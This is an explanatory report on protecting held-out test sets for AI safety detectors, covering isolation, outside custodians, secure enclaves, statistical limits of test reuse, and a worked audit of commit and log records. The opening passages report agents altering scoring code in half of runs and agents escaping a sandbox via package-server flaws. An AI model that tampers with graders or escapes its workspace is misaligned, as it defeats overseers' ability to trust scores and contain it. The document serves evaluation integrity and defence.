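When Atinafu and Cohen asked agents only to improve the score, the agents tried to alter the scoring code in half of the runs and never tried to read the test data. This gives little reassurance that agents will leave test files alone, because the models were TinyLlama and a version of Qwen, which are far less capable than the agents developers now use. The study used two kinds of agent in equal numbers, so the rate of exactly one half may mean that one kind tampered every time and the other never did.

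The file guard added a few per cent to the median running time, while protecting the scorer added about 25–31%. Neither guard protects against an agent that escapes its workspace through a flaw in the operating system, which the authors leave out of scope.

Researchers can also look for signs of leakage afterwards. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes a tripwire for systems that automate research. Researchers flip a random 20% or 30% of the test labels. With 20% flipped, a perfect classifier that hasn't seen the labels will match only 80% of them, because nothing in the examples shows which labels are wrong. A reported accuracy well above 80% is strong evidence that the system has seen the labels. The tripwire won't detect a system that has seen them but scores below 80%. A safety group would also need to store the true labels elsewhere for the real test.

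*AppSci-Bench* (2026) searches everything an agent could see during a run, including its files and the record of its model calls, for signs of leaked evaluation data. The search produced 348 hits over seven tasks, and a person who read them found no real leak. Some hits came from agents writing "ground truth" about test cases they had invented. This kind of search is useful for finding accidental leaks, but somebody has to read every hit, and it can miss an attack that an agent has reworded.

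The most reliable remedy is to keep the test split off any machine that the agent can reach. The agent gets only the development split, and the group copies the finished defence to another machine for the test. Network access needs limits too, but a list of approved sites isn't enough. In the Hugging Face incident, according to Houlamy and colleagues, the agents got out through flaws in a software package server they were allowed to use. Moving the files also doesn't help much if the test attacks come from a public collection, since the agent may find them online or its model may have trained on them.

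### Separating the detector from the answers

Houlamy and colleagues built SplitBench, which applies this separation to tests of coding agents. The agent works in one environment. When it finishes, SplitBench copies its work into a fresh environment and runs it there. A trusted program called the Oracle sends in the test inputs, receives the outputs, and compares them with expected answers that never enter either environment.

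The researchers converted 180 of the 202 tasks in two existing benchmarks, at a median cost of about $10 per task. SplitBench's grades matched the original graders' on 98.7% of the agents' attempts. The researchers then had agents attack the converted tasks, giving them all the grading code but not the answers. SplitBench rejected 75% of the completed attempts. Of the attempts it accepted, none got through because of a flaw in SplitBench, and most exploited weak tests in the original tasks. Keeping the answers secret is therefore not much use if a wrong solution can pass the test anyway.

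A safety group could test a detector in the same way. The trusted program would send one unlabelled text at a time, in random order, and the detector would return one number. The program should accept only numbers within a fixed range. In one SplitBench conversion, the Oracle reserved memory based on a number reported by the agent's program, so a huge number could have exhausted the machine's memory.

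The detector has to read the attacks to score them, so its code could store them or send them out. The test environment should therefore have no internet connection, and the group should get back only the agreed scores.

### Giving the key to an outsider

An outside custodian holds the test data and runs the frozen defence. MLCommons, an industry consortium, does this for AILuminate, its benchmark of how often chat models give unsafe answers. The first full version, released in December 2024, had 12,000 practice prompts for developers and another 12,000 that MLCommons kept hidden for official tests.

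ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on abstract puzzles, has used two test sets with different levels of secrecy. It tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set by sending the puzzles to the companies' servers, so it can't be certain that they stay secret. It reserves a fully private set for a contest in which entrants submit programs that run without internet access.

Builders of a small detector can use the stricter arrangement because they can give the custodian the whole detector. If a defence runs only on a company's servers, the custodian has to send the attacks there. The company then has a copy of the test, so testing later versions of the defence requires either new attacks or the company's promise that it deleted the old ones.

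The custodian also has to be independent, as the dispute over FrontierMath showed. The research institute Epoch AI introduced this benchmark of difficult mathematics problems in November 2024. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, and Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Some mathematicians who had written problems said they hadn't known about OpenAI's role.

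In January 2025, Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, and that Epoch was preparing a set of 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Epoch also said it should have been more open about the arrangement.

No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. But outsiders could not check whether it had, and few readers of the December score knew to ask. A custodian should publish who paid for the test, who owns it, who has seen which parts and what they agreed to in writing.

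The best person to hold the key is someone who gains nothing from a high score and can run the test alone. For a small group, this could be a researcher at another university. Before defence work starts, the group encrypts the test split, deposits it in an archive and gives that person the only key. It later sends the key holder the frozen detector, and the key holder publishes a signed list of every run, including failures. Ideally, the key holder also writes or commissions the test, because the detector's builders remember attacks they wrote themselves.

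### Secure hardware

A company may refuse to release its defence, and the custodian may refuse to release the attacks. They can still run the test inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't normally read. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues proposed using enclaves for AI benchmarks and built a prototype that tested a Llama 3.1 model.

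For a safety defence, the process could work like this:

1. Both sides inspect the evaluation program and agree on its hash.
2. The enclave loads the program, and the hardware signs a statement of that hash. This is called attestation.
3. Each side checks the signature and then sends its encrypted material, with a key that only the attested program can use.
4. The program runs the test and releases the score, along with a signed record of the hashes of the defence, the test data and the program.

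A reader who checks the record can confirm which program produced the score and which files it used. The record doesn't show whether the attacks were good or whether the builders had already seen them. It also doesn't show how many other versions the company tested, unless the custodian releases the data for one run only or publishes every record.

The slowdown can be small on suitable hardware. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured language models on Nvidia's H100 chips in secure mode and found an overhead below 7% for most typical queries. The larger burden is probably writing and inspecting an evaluation program that both sides accept, since a carelessly written error message could leak an attack.

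Everyone also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the physical security of the machine. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD enclaves with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the computer, so the company under test shouldn't host the enclave.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics, rather than trust in a chip, to show that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its secret inputs. The invented group could publish commitments to its detector and its test split, then prove that this detector flags 255 of these 300 attacks. A reader could check the proof without seeing either file.

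These proofs are still slow for large models. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang report proving one run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 300 attacks would take 75 hours if the group produced them one after another. A small detector should need much less time.

The reader has to trust the cryptography and the software that converts the model into a form suitable for proof. They also have to trust the labels, because the proof would be just as valid if the group had mislabelled half the attacks.

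A more basic limit of zero-knowledge proofs as access guards is that whoever produces an ordinary one needs both the model and the test data in readable form. If the detector's builders produce the proof, they can read every attack in the test, and the proof hides the test only from everyone else. Keeping the attacks from the builders would require a custodian to produce the proof, and the builders would then have to give the custodian their detector.

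## How much does each look at the test set cost, and may it be opened again?

A reader with a complete access record still has to judge how far the recorded openings of the test split undermine the final score. That depends mainly on the size of the test and how much the builders learned from each opening.

The calculations below use the invented group's 300 test attacks and treat them as independent. Detectors tend to catch or miss attacks from the same family together, so the real margins are wider.

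### Picking the best of 50

Suppose the group builds 50 versions of its detector, and each would catch exactly 80% of attacks in the long run. On 300 attacks, each version's score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 300), or 2.3 percentage points, so some versions will score above 80% by luck and others below.

If the group tests all 50 and publishes the best score, that score will be the luckiest one. The highest of 50 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.25 standard errors above the mean, or about 5 points here. So the group can expect to report about 85%, or 255 out of 300, for a detector that really catches 80%.

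This inflation grows slowly with the number of versions. The best of two would score about 81%, the best of ten about 83.5%, and the best of 1,000 about 87%.

The scores of real detector versions are usually correlated. Versions that differ by one rule or a slightly lower threshold catch mostly the same attacks, so an easy set of test attacks raises all their scores together, and picking the highest inflates the result less. If every pair of scores has correlation *r*, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). Two versions that each catch 80% but disagree on about 10 of the 300 attacks have a correlation of about 0.9. Picking the best of 50 such versions adds about 1.6 points, compared with 5 for independent versions.

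The group can avoid the problem by choosing a version on the development split and testing only that one. If it tests several, it should publish all the scores.

### From one defence to a quadrillion

Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin that holds whatever the detector's true rate is. For a defence fixed before the test, and *n* independent attacks, it is:

probability that the score is off by *t* or more ≤ 2 × e^(−2*nt*²)

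Setting the right-hand side to 5% and *n* to 300 gives *t* = √(ln(2/0.05) / 600) = 0.078, so with 95% confidence the score is within 7.8 points of the true rate. The usual margin for a detector scoring near 80% is about 4.5 points, but it relies on an approximation.

If the group fixes 50 defences in advance and wants a margin that covers them all, it can allow each a fiftieth of the 5% risk. The margin becomes √(ln(2 × 50/0.05) / 600), or 11.3 points, and it covers the best of the 50 however the group picks it.

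Now suppose the group tests one version at a time and learns only whether it beat the previous best. Each answer can send the design in one of two directions, so after 50 answers there are 2^50 possible designs, or about 1.1 quadrillion. The group builds only one of them, but the test attacks helped to determine which one, so the guarantee has to cover them all. The margin is √(ln(2 × 2^50/0.05) / 600), or 25.3 points.

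*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves the general rule behind this. If a process can end in at most *N* different results, and each would mislead with probability at most β if it were fixed in advance, then the result the process reaches misleads with probability at most *N* × β. To set *N*, it's enough to count the different sets of answers the builders could have received, without listing the possible results.

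The same counting method works for other kinds of feedback. An exact score on 300 attacks can take 301 values, so it reveals much more than a yes-or-no answer.

| What the builders learn from the test before the final version | Possible final defences | 95% margin on the final score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 7.8 points |
| One yes-or-no answer | 2 | 8.5 points |
| One exact score | 301 | 12.5 points |
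| Ten yes-or-no answers | 1,024 | 13.3 points |
| 50 yes-or-no answers | 2^50 | 25.3 points |
| 50 exact scores | 301^50 | 69 points |

By this measure, one early look at the score widens the margin from 7.8 to 12.5 points. The table has no row for reading the missed attacks, because a developer who has read them can write a rule for each one, and the method then gives no useful limit.

These are worst-case margins, which allow for builders who use every answer in the most misleading way possible. Most builders don't, but it can be done. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on competition leaderboards that works roughly as follows. Somebody submits 50 fake detectors that label 300 texts as attacks or benign by tossing a coin, and learns only whether each got more than half right. They reverse the labels of those that didn't, then let all 50 vote on every text. The combined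 detector should get about 63% of those texts right but only half of any new texts, so 50 yes-or-no answers are enough to produce 13 points of overfitting.

### What happened on ImageNet and Kaggle

Machine learning researchers reused public test sets for years, and this did less damage than these margins allow. By 2019, they had compared image classifiers on the same 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, for most of a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues then followed the original procedure to build a new test set of 10,000 images (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019).

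Accuracy on the new images was 11 to 14 points lower. A similar retest on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images, produced drops of 3 to 15 points. The pattern across models suggests that overfitting to the old test did not cause these drops. If it had, later improvements should have shrunk or vanished on the new test. Instead, models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, and the gaps between models were larger there. The researchers concluded that the new images were probably a little harder.

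*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later supported this. It found that the replicators' method of selecting images had made the new test harder than they intended. Correcting for this left about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, provides a cleaner comparison. Entrants can submit many times and see their scores on one part of the test data, but the final ranking depends on a second part that is used only once. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in over a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

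One possible explanation, from *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019), is that ImageNet models agree with one another far more often than their accuracy alone would suggest. Their scores are therefore highly correlated, so the best score is inflated less by luck, as with the 50 similar detectors above.

The evidence for language models is less reassuring. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote new school arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a popular benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and the researchers found signs that models had partly memorised the old ones. Memorisation is a different fault from tuning to scores, but it also leads readers to overestimate how well a model handles new problems.

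### Does that carry over to a small safety corpus?

Reusing a test set does less damage when the set is large. With 50,000 independent examples, picking the best of 50 equally good and independent models adds about 0.4 points to the winner's score, and the worst-case margin after 50 yes-or-no answers is about 2 points. With 300 examples, these figures rise to about 5 and 25 points. The size of ImageNet's test set would therefore have limited the damage even if every team had misused it.

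Safety developers also often learn more from a test than competition entrants do. Kaggle hides the answers and returns a score, but a developer with the test split on a laptop can read the 60 attacks a filter missed and add their wording to a list of banned phrases. The ImageNet retest used new images collected by the old procedure, so it provides little evidence about whether a detector works on new attack families.

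The point about similarity probably carries over. If a group has seen only scores and has changed one threshold a few times, its result is probably inflated by a point or two. If it rewrote its rules after reading the misses, nobody can sensibly estimate the inflation without a fresh test.

### Thresholdout

Some methods let builders reuse a test set while limiting what they learn from it. Dwork and colleagues propose one called Thresholdout. A program holds the test split and answers questions about each new version of the defence:

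1. The group sets a threshold (such as 1 point), a noise level and a budget.
2. For each version, the program computes the detection rate on the development attacks and on the test attacks.
3. It compares the gap between the two rates with the threshold, after adding random noise to the threshold.
4. If the gap is smaller, the program returns the development rate. The builders learn only that the two rates are close.
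5. If the gap is larger, it returns the test rate with random noise added, takes one off the budget and draws new noise for the threshold.
6. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise hides the influence of any single test attack, a property called differential privacy, so the builders can't fit their defence to particular attacks. Dwork and colleagues prove that, on a large enough test set, each version's test rate then stays close to its true rate, even when the builders used earlier answers to shape later versions. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the test set, and the budget, which counts only the large gaps, can grow with the square of that size.

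With 300 attacks, though, the noise is too large for the answers to be very useful. If the group has a budget of one and wants each version's test rate to be within 13 points of the truth with 95% confidence, the simplest form of the guarantee requires noise averaging at least 5 points on a returned score and 20 points on each comparison. The group would often fail to notice that a detector does 10 points worse on the test than in development. To get within 10 points over 50 versions, using the noise level from the paper's main theorem, it would need roughly 160,000 test attacks. The proofs are conservative, and a group could use less noise, but it would lose the guarantee.

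Thresholdout is also poorly suited to testing claims about new attack families. A detector usually does worse on families its builders never saw, so the gap between its training and test scores would exceed the threshold almost every time and quickly use up the budget.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for leaderboards, where people mainly want to know the best result so far. The program reports a new score, rounded to the nearest step, only if it is better than the best reported score by more than a fixed step. Otherwise it repeats the old best, so the builders can't learn from small changes in their scores.

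The Ladder's guarantee is narrower than Thresholdout's. The reported figure stays close to the true rate of the best version so far, but the guarantee doesn't cover the other versions. To halve the error, a group needs about eight times as many test attacks, compared with four times as many for a single defence fixed in advance. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) adds random noise to both the comparison and the reported score, which reduces the requirement to between five and six times as many.

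For a small test, it's simpler to count the possible answers again. In steps of 5 points, the best score so far can take 21 values and can only rise. Over 50 rounds, that allows about 1.6 × 10^17 sequences of answers, which gives a margin of about 27 points on 300 attacks. This is much smaller than the 69 points for 50 exact scores, but slightly larger than the margin for 50 yes-or-no answers.

### Stop at the first pass

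A simpler method helps more when the test set is small. In *The Generic Holdout*, Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) suggest telling researchers only whether an idea passed or failed on the held-out data, and stopping once one or a few ideas have passed.

The invented group could set a pass mark of 85% and submit up to 50 versions, building another after each fail and stopping at the first pass. It builds a tenth version only after nine fails in a row, so there is only one possible tenth version, and at most 50 possible versions in all. The margin is therefore 11.3 points, the same as if the group had written down all 50 before the test.

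Nakkiran and Błasiok illustrate this with a scientist who pretends that every idea has failed and keeps producing new ones without using the held-out data. The resulting list would include every idea that the real process could reach. Nobody has to write out the whole list, because the real process stops partway through it.

If the group submitted 50 independent versions, each with a true rate of 80%, there would be about a 55% chance that at least one reached the 85% pass mark. A pass therefore supports only the claim that the detector catches at least about 74% of such attacks, which is the pass mark minus the margin. For a better estimate, the group needs a second held-out set that it opens once, after the pass. The method fails if anyone sees the exact scores or reads the missed attacks.

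### When something goes wrong after the freeze

Groups also reopen test data, or open it early, because something has broken or the plan turns out to be unclear. Three cases from 2026 show what can happen.

In the preprint *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, the researchers previewed a defence's scores and then counted its successes over eight cases instead of nine. The defence used "canaries", harmful prompts that a company keeps secret and reruns after a model update to check whether its probe still catches them. The nine cases were attacked models in which the probe had lost at least 10 points of detection on one type of harm. In eight of them, the loss remained after the researchers reset the detection threshold.

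The registered plan named both sets. After the preview, the researchers chose the eight because two of the plan's three descriptions matched that set. The canaries triggered the alarm in all nine cases, but if they had missed the ninth, choosing the eight would have raised the reported rate from 89% to 100%. The preprint labels all four registered entries on the canaries as descriptive, so none counts as a confirmed prediction.

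In another part of the study, the researchers had run some fine-tuned models on one type of graphics chip and some on another. They had decided in advance that the comparison would stand only if a control run gave nearly identical internal activations on both chips. It didn't, so they reran the affected models on one chip and repeated three analyses. None of the registered verdicts changed. Because the rule was already set, readers don't have to wonder whether the researchers reran the work to get a better result.

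The second case is a preprint from outside AI safety, *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (Marincat, 2026). Marincat trained 60 small systems, each made of four linked calls to the same language model, and tested whether a system handles new combinations of arithmetic operations better when each call can't read the other calls' parts of the task.

Marincat's published plan was that nobody would run the main test until all 60 systems had finished training, but the program that ran the tests didn't enforce this. It tested each system as soon as it was ready, so 59 of the 60 results existed before the last system was finished. According to the preprint, summaries of the results could be inspected at that stage. A guard that blocked the test until all 60 systems were ready would have prevented this.

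A second fault then stopped the program that compiled the results. The plan's list of files gave 1,224 cases for one side test, but the evaluator had produced 2,448, because someone had calculated the expected number with two phrasings of each question instead of four. Marincat corrected two fields, kept the original list, and published the correction with a record of what had happened and in what order. According to the Git record, the correction came 33 seconds before the start of the program that gave the final verdict.

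Marincat reports that the correction came before the verdict but after people could see the results. The correction is still credible because the right number can be calculated from the frozen plan without knowing any scores (12 operations × 3 positions × 17 starting values × 4 phrasings = 2,448). People's early access to the results is a bigger weakness, although it is unlikely to explain the main finding. Hiding the other parts of the task raised accuracy by a median of about 0.85, and the smallest difference in any of the 12 matched pairs was 0.39. If the effect were 2 points, early access would matter much more.

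The third case is FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark in the dispute over OpenAI's access. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of its problems. Tier 4, the hardest part, had 50 problems when it launched in July 2025 and has 43 in the corrected version.

Scores from the two versions aren't comparable. A model that solved 20 of the original 50 problems scored 40%. If none of those 20 were later removed, the same answers would score 46.5% on the remaining 43. Corrections to questions or answers can also change which solutions count as correct. The error rate is a warning for smaller projects, since expert mathematicians wrote these problems and a well-funded institute checked them.

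### Correcting a test without flattering the defence

A safety group that removes badly labelled examples from its test set can inflate its score, because people usually look for errors among the attacks their detector missed. Suppose a detector catches 255 of 300 attacks and misses 45. The group reads the 45, finds that 15 are harmless, and removes them. The score rises from 85% to 89.5% (255 of 285), although the detector hasn't changed.

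The correction may be right in all 15 cases, but it is one-sided, because some of the 255 "caught" attacks are probably harmless too, and each of those is a false alarm. The group should check both caught and missed attacks, preferably with reviewers who don't know which are which. If it can't check everything, it can check a random sample.

The table sets out what a group can do after different kinds of mistake, and what it can still claim.

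| What happened after the freeze | What the group should do | What it can still claim |
|---|---|---|
| The test run crashed before anyone saw a score or a missed attack | Log the crash, fix the fault and run the test again | The planned claim |
| One number in the plan contradicts the rest of it | Publish a dated amendment and keep the original | The planned claim, if the frozen files alone settle the right number |
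| The plan allows two readings, and somebody has seen the scores | Report both readings | Whatever the less favourable reading supports |
| The test contains wrong labels or broken attacks | Check caught and missed attacks alike, then publish a new version of the corpus | The scores on both versions, side by side |
| The group changed the defence because of test results | Report the earlier score as the test result and the later one as a development result | Nothing about how the new defence generalises, until it passes a fresh test |

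An amendment should give the old text, the new text and the reason for the change. It should also state who had seen which results by then, so that readers can judge whether the results could have influenced the change. The group should get an external timestamp for the amendment before it reruns anything.

A corrected corpus needs a new tag, such as `corpus-v2`, and the `corpus-v1` tag should not be moved. The group should list every attack it removed, added or relabelled, with a reason for each. It should then run the same frozen defence on both versions, along with any rival defences used for comparison, because a correction can change their scores too.

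It also helps to say how much of the record supports the claimed order of events. The guardrail-probe preprint does this for 88 registered predictions that bear on its claims. For 83 of them, the commit containing the prediction came before the recorded time of the run. For two it didn't, and the other three have no recorded run time. The repository is private, so readers have to ask for the server's log, but they know which predictions to discount.

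### When to retire a test split

A group can rerun the same frozen defence on its test split as often as it likes, for example to show a reviewer that the score is reproducible. But if the test results influence the next version of the defence, the split becomes partly development data, and a high score on it is weaker evidence that the defence generalises.

A group that expects to test six versions could divide its 300 attacks into six sets of 50 and use each set once, or it could use all 300 every time. A fresh set of 50 gives a margin of 19.2 points for each version. If the group reuses all 300, the margin for the sixth version is 10.9 points when the builders have seen only five pass-or-fail results, and 23.2 points when they have seen five exact scores. So in the worst case, dividing the attacks is better only if the builders see exact scores.

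Once anyone building the defence has read the test attacks, the group should retire the split for that defence and its successors. It should record the date and the reason, and move the attacks into the development split, where they can still be used to check that a new version catches what the old one did. Testing the next generalisation claim requires new attacks, which must come from new families if the claim is about new families.

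A narrow failure strongly tempts researchers to reopen a test. In the study before the 60-system one, Marincat's plan required a median accuracy of 0.70 on the longer arithmetic problems, and the systems reached 0.6988. Marincat kept that result as a failure and registered a new study with newly generated operations. The new study passed, and the later preprint reports the two studies separately, with the first listed as a formal miss.

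## How would an outsider audit such a claim, step by step?

Suppose the invented group publishes its paper and its repository. According to the paper, the group tagged its corpus of 800 attacks on 3 March, began pushing defence code on 10 March and froze the detector on 10 April. The group opened the test split once, on 12 April, and the detector caught 255 (85%) of 300 attacks from three new families.

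One part of that account is false, and another is not supported by outside evidence. An auditor can find both problems with a few standard commands. The auditor should use a fresh copy of the repository on a machine that holds nothing valuable, because some of the checks run the group's code.

### When did the corpus exist?

The first two commands check who vouched for the corpus:

```
git verify-tag -v corpus-v1
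git rev-parse "corpus-v1^{commit}"
```

The first checks the tag's signature and prints its date. It needs the group's public key, which the auditor should get from somewhere other than the repository. The second prints the full hash of the tagged commit. The signature is valid, the date is 3 March, and the hash matches the one in the paper. But the date came from the group's own computer, so the next step is to look for an outside one:

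```
gh api --paginate "repos/OWNER/REPO/activity"
openssl ts -verify -in detector.tsr -data detector.sha256 -CAfile authority.pem
openssl ts -reply -in detector.tsr -text
```

The first of these shows the pushes that GitHub recorded. The other two check a signed timestamp and print its date. The group has a valid timestamp of 10 April for the detector's hash but none for the corpus, so the corpus's date depends on the push log. The first fault is that GitHub received defence code on 10 March but did not receive the tag or the branch containing the tagged commit until 20 March.

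The auditor then tests whether Git's own history puts the corpus first:

```
git log --all --reverse --format="%H %cd" -- detector/
git merge-base --is-ancestor corpus-v1 FIRST_COMMIT; echo $?
```

The top line of the first output shows the earliest defence commit. Its hash replaces `FIRST_COMMIT` in the second command, which prints 0 if the corpus commit is an ancestor of the defence commit and 1 if it isn't. Here it prints 1 because the group developed the corpus and the detector on separate branches and merged them later.

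When someone pushes a commit, Git also sends any ancestors that the server lacks. If the result had been 0, the push on 10 March would have included the corpus, and only the tag's name would have arrived late.

### Did the group score the attacks it tagged?

The next commands compare the tagged corpus with the released one and rebuild the split:

```
git diff --stat corpus-v1 detector-v1 -- corpus/
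python scripts/make_split.py --seed 17 --out resplit.csv
diff resplit.csv corpus/split.csv
```

Neither comparison finds a difference, and no family appears in both splits. This shows that nobody edited the list by hand afterwards, but the group could still have tried several seeds before settling on 17, so it may not have chosen the families at random.

The test program might also have read its attacks from somewhere other than the tagged files. The group ran its tests with Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, an Inspect log includes the input, output, correct answer and score for each example. The auditor therefore extracts the 300 attacks from the log of 12 April, hashes each one and finds that all 300 match the tagged files.

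The auditor searches for duplicates by comparing every test attack with every development attack using word 3-grams. The highest resemblance is 0.38, below the threshold of 0.5. The auditor also skims the closest pairs and finds nothing suspicious.

### How many times did the group open the test?

The group's access record has one entry, for 12 April. The auditor compares it with the evaluation logs:

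```
inspect log list --json --log-dir logs
inspect log dump logs/FILE
```

The first command lists the logs and the second prints one of them as text. The list should include failed and interrupted runs, since Inspect writes logs for those too. Two of the logs contain the test attacks:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2 April | 12 April |
| Detector | An earlier commit | The frozen version |
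| Uncommitted changes | No | No |
| Attacks caught | 240 of 300 (80%) | 255 of 300 (85%) |

The run on 2 April is the second fault. If the folder had held only one log, that still wouldn't have proved that the group opened the test split only once, because it could have deleted other logs.

The auditor then checks out the frozen detector, installs the package versions listed in the log, and runs it again:

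```
git worktree add ../rerun detector-v1
```

It catches 255 of the 300 attacks, and its false-positive rate on the benign test examples matches the paper's.

The auditor should count the results with a separate script, since rerunning the original would repeat any mistakes in it. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (Bronder, 2026), a preprint in which a language model plays a text adventure, reports two faults found this way in a frozen analysis script. One was a fixed number where the script should have used each game's own budget. The preprint also reports errors in the logged verdicts. In one game the player wrote "But I do not halt yet", and the system logged this as a decision to stop. A recount of the verdicts would have repeated that error, so the auditor should also read some of the raw records.

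The last check covers the plan and the group's list of deviations:

```
git log -p -- PLAN.md DEVIATIONS.md
```

The plan allowed one opening, after the freeze. The list of deviations doesn't mention 2 April, so the earlier run is an unreported deviation.

### What the late tag costs

The late tag removes the evidence that the group fixed the corpus before starting on the detector, but it doesn't change the count of 255 out of 300. The outside record shows only that some defence code existed by 10 March and that the corpus existed by 20 March.

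The date on the tag may well be accurate, since people forget to push branches. But for at least ten days the group could have tried a half-built detector on possible test families and kept those it handled well. An outsider can't use the record to put an upper limit on how much this could have raised the score. If the group left out one family of 100 attacks, and the final detector catches 40 of them, the result with that family included would be 295 of 400, or 74%.

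The auditor can look for signs of such selection by running the last detector version pushed before 20 March on all eight families. It catches 48% of the development attacks and 45% of the test attacks, so the test families weren't unusually easy for it. This result is mildly reassuring, but the check can't reveal a family that the group never published.

The push on 20 March is still useful because it came before the first recorded test run. The group can't have dropped a family in response to either logged score.

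### What the second opening costs

How much the extra opening weakens the claim depends on what the group changed afterwards and what it had seen. If it had run the same detector twice, the extra run would not weaken the claim. If it changed the detector after seeing only the score of 240, the worst-case margin would grow from 7.8 to 12.5 points, and the 85% would support a true rate of at least 72.5% instead of 77.2%. Both of these minimum rates are somewhat too high because they treat the attacks as independent.

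The log from 2 April contains every test attack and shows which 60 the detector missed. Comparing the two detector versions shows that the group added six phrases to its rules between the runs. Four of those phrases occur in attacks missed on 2 April and in none of the development attacks. Somebody almost certainly read the missed attacks, so no useful margin applies to the later score.

The 85% is therefore a development result. Only the first score, 80% with a margin of error of 7.8 points, is still valid as a test result, and it applies to the earlier version of the detector. The new rules may help with new attacks, but the group needs a fresh test to find out.

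Given both faults, the group can claim that an earlier version of its detector caught 240 of 300 attacks from three families held out from development. It can also claim that the corpus existed by 20 March, but it should add that defence work had already begun by then. It should also report that a later version, revised after the test, caught 255.

The group could have avoided part of this problem by putting the log behind the same access guard as the original test files, because anyone who can open an ordinary Inspect log of a test run has a copy of the test.

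### How a log ties a score to code

An evaluation program can link a score to the code that produced it by logging, when it runs, the hash of the current Git commit, whether the working copy differed from that commit, and the results. An auditor can then check out the commit, see the detector and scoring rules, and rerun them. Publishing a hash of the log makes later edits to it detectable.

Inspect records most of this by default. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists fields including the creation time, task file, model, settings and package versions. It also lists the code repository's origin, the commit, and a "dirty" flag, which is true if there were uncommitted changes or untracked files.

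The gaps matter for an audit:

- The code version can be missing altogether.
- The flag shows that something differed from the commit but not what. Some tools record more. Older versions of the Python kit for Braintrust, a commercial evaluation service, could attach the uncommitted changes themselves, according to Braintrust's *Running evaluations per git commit SHA*.
- The log gives the dataset's name, location and example identifiers, but the documented fields don't include a hash of its contents. An auditor has to compare the texts, as above.

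Inspect also saves its logs inside the working folder by default. Unless Git is set to ignore the log folder, the first log will count as an untracked file and make every later run look dirty. The group should fix this before the final run, or the flag won't distinguish real changes from saved logs.

The biggest limit is that an author can edit the log file directly, without using Inspect's score-editing function, which keeps the old value along with the editor's name and reason. UK AISI warns that "whoever wrote a log controls every field in it", mainly as a security matter, because retrying or rescoring a log can run code named in the log. Auditors are safer using version 0.3.286 or later, in which editing a log or recomputing its totals no longer imports those code files, according to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026).

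### Eighteen seconds

Bronder's July 2026 preprint relies heavily on this kind of log. The player in its text adventure has a limited budget and must eventually declare whether it has completed its quest. The game engine tracks whether the quest is complete, so the system can score each declaration without a human or another model judging it.

Bronder committed the rules for the second series of experiments at 01:35:01 UTC on 9 July. The main run started 18 seconds later, and its Inspect log records that commit and a clean working copy. If the log is genuine, the rules came before the main run's results. However, Bronder had completed a trial run just before committing them.

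A smaller run is recorded under the same commit, but with uncommitted changes. Bronder thinks these were most likely in an analysis script, but a reader can't confirm this from the flag. The uncertainty affects one of the preprint's main findings. In the main run, the player made a false declaration in 18 of 59 comparable games. In the smaller run, which added one sentence explaining how to win, it made none in 58. A reader can find the extra sentence in the logs, but can't rule out other differences in the game.

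Bronder argues that forging the order would mean fabricating runs that took hours and used millions of tokens. This seems too strong, because a dishonest author could run the experiment, write rules to suit the results, and commit them with an earlier date. They would then only need to replace the commit hash in a genuine log, leaving the transcripts unchanged.

Nothing suggests that Bronder did this, and Bronder reports in the preprint that a registered prediction from a later experiment failed. But Bronder made the repository public only when submitting the paper, so the published log hashes guard only against later changes. Bronder acknowledges that authors control their own commit dates and that no outside registry held the rules. The next series is due to have third-party registration and cryptographic timestamps.

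A group could close the gap by getting an external timestamp for the rules and the code before the run, and another for the log as soon as the run ends.

### The same checks on Antares-Smaug

Khan and P's preprint on attacks against the Laya model passes the hash check because the two hashes it gives for the frozen sanitiser's source code match. One was reportedly recorded before the first held-out result, and the other was computed for the paper. But Khan and P published both in the same document, after the experiments, so the match shows that their account is consistent, not that they recorded the first hash before seeing the result.

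The preprint gives only the first 16 of the hash's 64 characters. Like the shortened commit hashes in Zhang's physics preprint, a truncated hash is weak protection against a dishonest author, but this matters less than the missing date.

Khan and P wrote 15 predictions to a file before the relevant runs. They acknowledge that the file times are the only record of when they did this and that "there is no external time stamp". The preprint doesn't give one for the sanitiser either.

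An auditor with the 26 result files could recompute the attack rates and compare the files with the partial hashes in the appendix. To rerun the adversarially fine-tuned models, the auditor would have to train them again, because Khan and P didn't save them. Most reassuringly, Khan and P list as a deviation a sixteenth prediction added after some results were in, and they report that six of the 16 failed.

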